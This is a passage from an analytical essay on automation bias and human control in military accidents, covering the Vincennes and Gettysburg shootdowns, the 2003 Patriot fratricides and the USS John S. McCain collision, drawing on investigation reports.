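Crowe called the misreading of altitude "by far the most puzzling mistake". A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, consulted by Fogarty, suggested "scenario fulfilment". Once the coordinator was sure an F-14 was attacking, his mind may have distorted whatever did not fit. Fogarty also offered two simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out only ranges, which were falling, and his listeners may have taken them for altitudes. Or he may have swapped the two figures on his readout. The evidence for each explanation is at most circumstantial.

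The display made the mistake harder to catch, whatever caused it. The large screens could not show altitude in real time. An officer watching them saw a symbol labelled F-14 approaching the ship and heard on the voice circuit that the aircraft was diving. To check, he had to select the track, find its altitude among the other entries on a readout, and compare two readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or diving.

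Rogers's own display was showing the gunboats. Golf Whiskey did not look at the readout directly in front of him, though Crist wrote that a quick glance would have shown him the altitude increasing. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men reporting to him.

Crist's criticism is fair, but Golf Whiskey was also doing too many jobs. He advised the captain, coordinated air defence for the ship and the force, and handled radio reports on both the surface battle and the air picture. Fogarty concluded that this load had weakened his ability to assess the track for himself. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator might have provided a second check, but he was inexperienced, and Rogers' reorganisation had left him working largely as a console operator. The tactical information coordinator thought him weak and took on a leading role.

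Most of the recommended changes concerned the interface. Fogarty wanted an option to put altitude on the large screens and an IFF box whose range setting followed the hooked track. Crowe suggested displaying the word "ascending" or "descending". He also thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest without looking back and forth between displays. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

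### Was it automation bias?

People often cite the Vincennes shootdown as a case of automation bias, and some suspected the Aegis system early on. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Navy leaders feared for weeks that the system would be blamed, until leaks from the investigation pointed to its operators.

The recordings contradict the usual version of the claim. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on its data alone. The head of the Aegis programme office at the Naval Surface Warfare Center said the recordings were as good as any his analysts had worked with. Experiments on automation bias typically test whether people follow a machine when it is wrong. On Vincennes the computers had the altitude right and the captain acted on a spoken report that contradicted them, so if anything his crew relied on the machine too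 little.

The F-14 identification fits the claim somewhat better, because it began with an equipment reading. But the equipment had probably picked up a real signal, and the supervisor attached it to the wrong aircraft. The typed label then made his judgement look like data. Crist described the entry as a "positive, authoritative identification". Officers who trusted it were relying on a colleague's judgement, though they may not have seen it that way.

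Trust in Aegis had a clearer effect outside the ship. Admiral Less had no usable live data link and could not check the reports from Vincennes. Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among the reasons Less agreed to the attack.

Through the data link, Captain David Carlson of Sides saw much the same picture as Rogers. He judged the aircraft no threat because it was climbing, slow for a fighter and emitting no radar signals, and because no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. When he heard that Rogers intended to shoot, he reviewed the evidence and began to doubt himself. Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team, he told the U.S. Naval Institute author, and "must know something I don't know", and Carlson did not object. His own operators worked out from the Mode III code that the aircraft was a commercial flight, but he learned this only after the missiles had hit.

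The crew of Sides read the same track correctly, which shows that it was possible. But the comparison is not fair to Rogers' crew, because Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying straight at it.

Nobody knows whether correct altitude reports would have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted it, arguing that without the F-14 label the track would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile", closing and silent. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The recordings cannot resolve this because investigators could not recover the console actions of Rogers, Golf Whiskey or the tactical action officer. The only evidence of what those three had on their readouts is their own testimony.

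Rogers also had only about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up most of his attention. Crowe treated this pressure as beyond the captain's control, but the U.S. Naval Institute article disputes that. By its account, Rogers asked permission to fire on the gunboats at 06:39, and his ship entered Iranian territorial waters about a minute later, before the boats turned towards him at 06:42. Crowe disclosed the time of that turn to Congress in 1992. The published report had mentioned neither that time nor the crossing. If this account is right, Rogers helped create the battle that left him so little time for the airliner.

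Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist still sent Golf Whiskey a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain, but Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

### Gettysburg's missing friends

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. It had rejoined the group only three or four days before the shootdown, and had spent just seven of the previous 45 days with it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation at length, adds that the cruiser took no part in planning the group's first attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen.

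The attack took place on 21 December. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges of the Gettysburg told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to raise concerns. The plan for the air wing's role in the defence had also gone out without full approval from the air and missile defence commander, and some units involved never received it.

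Gettysburg's crew had two main electronic means of recognising a friendly jet, IFF and Link 16. Link 16 is a data network that carries, among other things, the positions friendly aircraft report for themselves. Both systems had been failing for weeks. According to Marine Corps Times, which examined the investigation report, Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. on the day of the attack.

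The IFF trouble was harder to recognise because it was intermittent, and it took several forms. Sometimes the screen kept showing old replies or failed to display Mode 5, the current encrypted military mode. Sometimes the system failed to match replies with tracks from the network that pools radar data between ships and aircraft. Some tracks appeared to spiral.

Other sensors were also less useful than usual. The E-2D radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing.

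The crew on watch did not know that IFF was faulty. People who had noticed the failures had not properly reported them up the chain of command. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had taken over in the combat information centre while the F/A-18s were returning to the carrier. The investigators wrote that the crew worked from an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

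Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the jets came back, and observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s were still flying back to the carrier. The cruiser's crew tagged them "unknown" instead of "friendly" and then mistook them for Houthi anti-ship missiles.

Gettysburg fired two missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The two men in the first jet saw a launch and assumed the target was a drone. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The pilot of the second jet switched on his afterburners and considered ejecting, but the other missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

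At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly forces, on what others had identified as an enemy missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain did not order anyone to cease fire, hold fire or break off. A prompt order could hardly have saved the first jet, and because the ship launched both missiles within about a minute, only a very quick order could have protected the second. Most of the delay came after the launches, when the danger was that the ship would shoot again.

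### The captain and the software

Investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They found that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that it was "neither responsible nor prudent". He had low situation awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. The investigators did not accept the faulty equipment as an excuse, because they believed he could have understood and addressed both its faults and his watch team's weaknesses. They also believed that people at several other levels could have prevented the shootdown.

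Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators held the whole chain of command partly responsible for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had accumulated in the strike group.

Hodges left the ship in January 2025 at the end of what the Washington Times describes as a standard two-year tour, so the departure is poor evidence of punishment. The Navy says it has held people accountable but has not published their names or any penalties.

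The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It mentions no equipment fault. Anyone who read only this summary would reasonably conclude that the crew had misused working equipment.

On the day the Navy released the investigation, its officers gave reporters a fuller account than the press release. According to The War Zone, they said that combat operations involving more than 30 warships had exposed Aegis software problems. One officer said the IFF problem behind the Gettysburg incident was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". Since the shootdown, the Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies and had begun 15 training initiatives.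 Although the money went towards Aegis defects in general rather than the IFF fault alone, it suggests that the Navy regarded the software as a serious part of the problem.

### Correct data misread, degraded data believed

No single instruction about how far to trust Aegis would have worked on both ships. Vincennes' crew would have done better to believe the altitude on their readouts, but trusting the screens more would only have made Gettysburg's crew surer that the returning jets were not friendly.

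The Gettysburg shootdown is the better example of automation bias, because the crew took the absence of a friendly identification as information about the aircraft. That absence is weak evidence even when the ship's own equipment is working, and it may mean nothing when the equipment is failing. Operators cannot allow for a fault that nobody has told them about. "Bias" is therefore a rather harsh word for the new watch, who relied on a system they had been given no reason to doubt. Those who knew of the faults and did not pass them on were responsible for the more serious failure.

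That defence is only partly convincing. The investigators found "multiple data points" from which the crew should have known the aircraft were friendly, even without a working IFF. Hodges also had more opportunity than a console operator to find out the condition of his equipment.

The two cases call for different repairs. Showing altitude on the large screens would have given Rogers and Golf Whiskey a chance to notice that the spoken reports were wrong. The crew of Gettysburg needed to know the condition of the equipment behind the display. If a system can detect its own IFF fault, it can mark a track "unknown, IFF degraded" instead of just "unknown". Self-checks may miss intermittent faults, so the watch also needs a procedure, such as a list of current faults that each operator reads before taking over a console. Designers who use coactive design look for repairs like these.

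Expectation mattered on both ships, so better displays would not have solved everything. Rogers' crew had heard warnings of an attack over the holiday weekend, and Hodges' crew had just faced a volley of drones and missiles. In both cases, someone elsewhere also had better information than the captain who fired. In 1988, operators on Sides recognised a commercial code at about the moment of launch, and in 2024 the strike group's lawyer saw friendly symbols where others had seen a missile. Neither discovery reached the firing captain in time to stop the first shot. Better displays on the cruiser would have done little about that problem, which calls for a short, rehearsed way for anyone in the force to stop an engagement, and for people who expect to use it.

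The public evidence is more complete for the 1988 shootdown than for the 2024 one. Fogarty's team could compare testimony with second-by-second recordings, and much of that comparison is public. The Navy removed many of the conclusions from the published Gettysburg report. Outsiders can still establish that the crew misunderstood the state of their equipment, but not exactly what each operator saw before the captain fired.

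### Friendly-fire losses in 2026

The causes of two incidents during the 2026 war with Iran are less settled. On 2 March, CENTCOM announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es; all six crew members survived. Later press accounts, summarised in Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter, but officials had not confirmed this. On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The full investigation continues.

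## Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system can assign identities by itself, whereas people assigned the identities that led to the shootdowns by Vincennes and Gettysburg. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot software classified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as enemy missiles, and Patriot batteries shot both down, killing three airmen.

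American Patriot units fought 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war, two against allied aircraft and nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

### Two soldiers and their screens

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, a compartment mounted on a truck. Riggs (2004), who was embedded with a Patriot battalion as a television reporter, describes the station in *Blue On Blue*. Two soldiers sit side by side at radar screens, the tactical control officer on the right and the tactical control assistant on the left. The assistant uses a joystick to hook a track and start identifying it. Several batteries report to a battalion command post, where a tactical director coordinates them.

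The software classifies a track by comparing its flight path and other characteristics, including any IFF reply, with stored criteria. Its classes include tactical ballistic missiles, such as Scuds, which threaten troops and bases, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery itself. According to *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, a 1997 Army manual, the software also determines which tracks are hostile and in what order to engage them, and shows the results to the crew.

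*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the Patriot's separate settings for identification and engagement. Tracks are labelled friend, unknown or hostile by the operator in manual identification and by the software in automatic identification. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the software ranks the targets but the operator must fire. In automatic engagement mode, the software fires unless the operator stops it. The crew is therefore in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, but in either mode the screen may show an identification that no person has checked.

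A crew that doubts a track can repeat the IFF query, call up the track's speed, consult the battalion, or hold fire. It can also abort a missile in flight. It may have a minute or less to do all of this.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Engineers took the mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely. The mode also gives operators few opportunities to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

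Early studies found the software "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It reversed that policy in the 1991 Gulf War, because engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to control step by step. In Hawley's view, Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds then made the Army complacent. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, Army guidance described automatic engagement as the default.

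### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The missile hit it at 23:48 GMT, at 17,938 feet, just as it was beginning its descent, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry.

The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen displayed a symbol for one coming straight at the battery. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

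The Patriot crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The airmen could have followed procedures for flying home without IFF, but only if they had known about the fault. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though a Tornado whose IFF had lost power might not have answered in that mode either.

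The battery was also cut off from the wider air picture. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio, through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The board believed that a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The board estimated that they had about one minute to decide. Hawley has put the time at under ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different intervals. The crew fired, and the board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

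The rules of engagement entitled the crew to fire in self-defence, and American investigators found no negligence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports their explanation that the Tornado's IFF failed and Patriot therefore misidentified it. The RAF board listed the IFF fault as one of eight sets of contributory factors, which also included the classification criteria, the crew's training and the rules of engagement. The British explanation is better because IFF equipment breaks down in ordinary use and an air defence system has to be safe when it does.

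Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* goes further, arguing that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss. This is hard to reconcile with the board's finding that a valid encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

Public accounts also disagree about the engagement mode. The board says the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode, and Kahn and colleagues write that an operator confirmed the engagement in some of the 2003 incidents. Hawley, however, attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. If an operator did confirm the launch, requiring that approval did very little to protect the Tornado.

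### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Some crews knew that Patriot could show missiles that did not exist. In Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs watched soldiers react to the symbol of an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in yelling "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but according to an internal Army report, nobody warned the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's training system could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

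*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, explains that when Patriot radars close to one another tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile trajectory, known as a ghost track.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission over Iraq. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its battalion command post, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the track and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command, the US headquarters for the war, found that these reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". But if interference between radars had created the track,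 the second radar's report did not independently confirm the first.

The tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of the flight. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker picked up White's jet.

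Central Command's summary supports this version. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes it as saying that the command post violated proper procedures by ordering the battery "to launch status". The Washington Post's paraphrase, that the command post ordered a launch, misses the difference between getting ready to fire and firing. The standby rule was meant to give people a second look, but in automatic mode the battery fired once it was ordered to get ready.

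Riggs adds details from unnamed Army sources. The screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the second battery's own position. The crew could have pressed one tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but they fired before anyone checked. On the screen of another battery, about 100 miles to the south, the symbol for the other F/A-18 in White's flight changed to that of a missile. The officers there also had orders to launch, but they were further from the front, had time to examine the flight data, and held fire.

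These details need some caution because Riggs had left the battalion by then, and his report that the Tornado appeared on the screen as a cruise missile conflicts with the RAF's findings. Recordings could not settle the matter because, according to his sources, none of the battalion's data recorders worked.

Central Command took no disciplinary action. According to Hawley, an Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and a clear case of hindsight bias.

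### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The first was that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown the problem repeatedly, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it properly.

The second was the lack of a shared air picture. The board found that the links between Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft, and the ability to match their tracks, were "simply not there", and that a battery could be "very much alone". Many people had assumed that these systems routinely exchanged data and matched tracks.

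The third problem was that Patriot operated largely automatically and the Army trained its crews to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But in 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

At that ratio, even very good software produces a troubling share of false alarms. Suppose it mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would misidentify about four aircraft. Since there were nine real missiles, nearly a third of the missiles on the screen would be friendly aircraft. The real exposure was greater, because about 60 batteries were scanning the sky and one aircraft could pass several of them. The board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft.

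It recommended giving operators more control over major actions, with new software, displays and training to support this. It also recommended repairing Mode 4 and providing safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### Monitoring as a job

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the laboratory's answer. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for taking soldiers' abilities into account when it develops equipment.)

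According to Hawley, the designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. They paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train people for them, or how this division of work affected the combined reliability of crew and machine. A series of tests showed that the software misclassified tracks. Later upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and training and operating procedures did not reflect it. Meanwhile, the Patriot community taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Hawley calls the result "unwarranted trust in automation".

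Patriot's operators had gradually become supervisors of an automatic process. A supervisor has to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and understand the wider situation well enough to know when to step in. Hawley says people are very poor at both. Supervisors have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and like other people outside the control loop, they are slow to take over when something goes wrong. He doubts it is reasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

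The Army's training did not prepare crews for this job. Its board of inquiry criticised an emphasis on "rote drills" over judgement. Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, and their commanders took smooth drills as proof of readiness. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to "such a limited standard". The RAF inquiry complained more narrowly that the crew who shot down the Tornado had learned to recognise generic threats but not false alarms.

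Riggs's reporting suggests that the soldiers did not trust Patriot blindly. The battalion involved in the F/A-18 shootdown had been arguing with Raytheon about false tracks for weeks. The day after White's death, one of its batteries saw fifteen missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with the command post, but held fire even though it was authorised to shoot. The soldiers had learned to doubt Patriot but had not learned how to tell which tracks were false. According to Riggs's sources, the track that led the battalion to shoot at White did not resemble any false track they had seen before.

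*Machine Failing* makes a stronger objection, that even more experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left them very little time or information to overrule the software. It traces the shootdowns to the way the Army bought that software. Developers fixed the requirements first, and operators tried the software only when it was too late to change the basic design. Operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in training.

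Hawley largely agrees about the origins, and he warns against blaming operators too much. But crews could do more than the objection implies. The crew of the battery to the south appears to have saved an aircraft by reading its flight data, and the RAF board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Better training would have helped crews use the seconds they had, although it could not have given them more time.

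### Changes after the shootdowns

After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Units now needed specific permission from an Air Force controller for each engagement, which Hawley considered impractical because ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a unit to get it. The decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested during the war. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

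The Army's slower changes included trying out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, because it believed two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. An operational test in 2006 combined the center with new software. Hawley, whose team took part, found that crews were completing the training events without reaching the required performance. Friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. Army evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the current training standard prepared them for.

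Ten years later Hawley saw some progress. He thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. It had added oversight of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But the training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became fully proficient. When tests departed from the script, the same kinds of mistakes occurred.

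In 2017 Hawley wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He added that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of supervision. Pentagon policy required "positive human control", a phrase nobody had clearly defined, and in his experience people claimed to have met the requirement when they had little more than "a warm body" at the console. His judgement is based on his own long experience rather than a controlled comparison, but he had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper.

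### Patriot and Aegis compared

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that organisations can make automation bias more or less likely. Both systems can identify tracks, recommend targets and fire without human action. They contend that the Army organised itself to favour the system's decisions, while the Navy organised itself to favour people's.

For the Army, Kahn and colleagues cite the automatic default, the rote training and the confidence left over from the 1991 Gulf War. For the Navy, they cite the several qualified sailors who help identify a track and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Aegis also lets a crew switch on separate rules for particular tasks, such as querying IFF within a chosen area or removing weather clutter. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that IFF equipment may malfunction. Kahn and colleagues don't claim that the Navy's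 approach prevents accidents. They treat Vincennes as the opposite failure, in which a crew did not believe a system that was right.

The Gettysburg shootdown, which became public in detail only after this contrast was drawn, weakens it. Gettysburg had the larger staff and a captain who made the decision himself, but the extra people did not provide an independent check because they shared the same false belief about their equipment. Having more people had not helped in the F/A-18 case either.

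The Navy manual says that if time is short and no correct IFF reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Patriot crew that followed this rule would have fired at the Tornado.

The comparison is partly right, because the Navy left more of the identification and the firing decision to people, while the Army made automatic engagement its default. But this difference in role allocation does not show that Navy crews are better at recognising when their equipment is wrong. Three shootdowns by Aegis ships and Patriot batteries are also too few to rank the two services, even before allowing for their different missions. A fourth, by the Vincennes, happened 15 years before the Patriot cases.

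### When there is no time for a slower check

Missile defence may leave too little time for a division of roles that slows the response. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A software timing error caused the failure, not a hesitant crew, but it shows how many people one missed missile can kill. Hawley himself thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a mass ballistic missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who tried to control each engagement. He warns that crews can also trust the automation too little and hold it back when they need it. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder than the one in Iraq, with missiles and hostile aircraft arriving together.

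This is a good argument for automatic fire against a mass attack, but not for using it whenever Patriot is switched on. In 2003 enemy missiles were rare and friendly aircraft were common. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire, by the RAF's estimate, and the supposed missile was heading for the battery itself. A commander could have accepted more risk to the battery to protect returning aircraft. The Air Force did this after the second shootdown, but so broadly that Patriot could hardly do its main job.

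Several of the repairs would also have taken none of the crew's time. Planners could have routed returning aircraft away from the batteries, and engineers could have narrowed the criteria for identifying missiles to weapons Iraq was likely to have. The RAF recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, which would probably have revealed the Tornado's fault hours before the aircraft came near the battery. White thought the most useful change would have been a launcher control that separated "ready" from "fire".

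## The USS John S. McCain collision and the question of who had control

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned in front of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten of its sailors died in the collision. This ship-handling accident involved no weapons, but it shows a failed handover of control more clearly than any weapons case, because nobody had to identify a target or guess an enemy's intentions, and the ship's logs recorded which console had the steering. The captain ordered his crew to move control of the throttles to another console, and control of the steering moved too. The nearest parallel is the Patriot battery that fired when its command post told it to get ready.

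### Two modes of steering

The McCain had a new Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, built by Northrop Grumman, which combined radar, digital maps and ship control on touchscreens. Miller, Rose and colleagues, reporters for ProPublica, write that the Navy wanted it partly to reduce the crew needed. A destroyer's bridge could hold a dozen sailors or more, but the new system needed as few as three.

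The ship's main control console had two stations side by side, the helm and the lee helm. The helm had a physical wheel for steering, while the throttles were sliders on a screen. The lee helm could take over the throttles, the steering or both, as could other stations, including one at the back of the ship called aft steering.

In the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moved between stations only after a sailor at each had pressed a button to agree. In backup manual mode, the software automatically offered control to the other stations, and any of them could take it without another station's agreement. The designers allowed this so that, if an attack destroyed the bridge, sailors elsewhere could steer without waiting for an answer from the crew there.

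The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, often chose backup mode because he distrusted the system. The system gave 63 alerts in August 2017, most of them about steering and most quickly fixed. He was taking the ship to Singapore partly so that technicians could examine it. At about 04:35 that morning the system raised another false alarm, and he ordered the helmsman to switch to backup mode. He believed this gave him more direct control.

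His distrust was reasonable, since he had seen the mode's faults. But he did not know the main risk of the mode he chose instead, which removed the safeguard against an accidental transfer of control.

### Five minutes in the Singapore Strait

At 05:19 Sanchez noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time. The helmsman had taken over so that another sailor could eat, and had steered the ship by himself only six times before. Sanchez ordered the crew to split the work, leaving steering at the helm and moving throttle control to the lee helm. He had not planned the split, and the crew had rarely practised it.

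The ship had two propeller shafts, and the crew had to transfer control of each one separately. A supervisor leaned over the helmsman's screen and used a drop-down menu to transfer control of the port (left) shaft to the lee helm. Before he could transfer the starboard shaft, control of the steering also went to the lee helm.

Nobody has established which action transferred control. All three sailors at the console denied touching anything that could have done it. Professional Mariner quotes investigators' finding that the steering mode changed from backup to computer-assisted at 05:20:39, the same moment that control moved. In its report *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, ruled out a malfunction. The board thought someone had probably used the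 lee helm to take control, according to PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, which reproduces all 27 of the board's findings.

The helmsman turned his wheel, felt no response and called out that he had lost steering. He had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right to stay on course. The transfer centred the rudder, so the ship began to drift left.

Sanchez then slowed the ship, which made the turn worse. The throttles had been "ganged", or linked, so that moving one moved both, but the transfer had unlinked them. When the lee helmsman reduced speed, only the port shaft slowed. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the starboard shaft kept driving at 20 knots for another 68 seconds and pushed the ship further left. Sanchez later recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudder centred while the ship swung hard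 to port.

An officer told the sailors in aft steering to take over. The helm and aft steering each had a large red button that transferred control to the station where it was pressed. Many of the crew believed that it sent control aft, and they lost part of the last minute before the collision because of this mistake. The times below come from Miller and colleagues.

| Time | Where the steering was | Where the crew thought it was |
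|---|---|---|
| Before 05:20:39 | Helm | Helm |
| From 05:20:39 | Lee helm | Nowhere, because it had failed |
| From 05:23:01 | Aft steering, after a sailor there pressed the red button | Aft steering |
| Seconds later | Helm, after a sailor on the bridge pressed the red button there | Aft steering |
| From 05:23:27 | Aft steering | Aft steering |

When aft steering took control, its station was already set to 33 degrees of left rudder, so the rudder swung hard the wrong way, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. The crew was supposed to match each station to the ordered rudder angle before a transfer, according to The Diplomat (2017), but did not. The tanker, the Alnic MC, struck the McCain at 05:23:58.

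The tanker's crew had little chance to help prevent the collision. Its captain saw the destroyer turn and presumed it would pass safely ahead, according to the Singapore Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018). The McCain had not broadcast that it had lost steering, although Sanchez's standing orders required it to do so. According to the US Navy's account, neither ship tried to contact the other by radio, but the tanker's voyage recorder shows that its captain called the McCain at about 05:21 and got no reply.

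### A small green box

The screens at the helm and lee helm both showed which station had the steering, in a small box with green text slightly larger than 12-point type. The system displayed the correct information where people under pressure did not look, as the Vincennes's system had with the airliner's altitude.

The link between the throttles was just as easy to miss. A checkbox on the screen linked the two shafts. The lee helmsman remembered ticking it, but according to the logs, the shafts kept working separately. With a pair of levers, he would probably have felt that he was moving only one, and the officers behind him could have seen the gap between them. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* reports that the NTSB made a similar point about losing the feel and visibility of mechanical controls.

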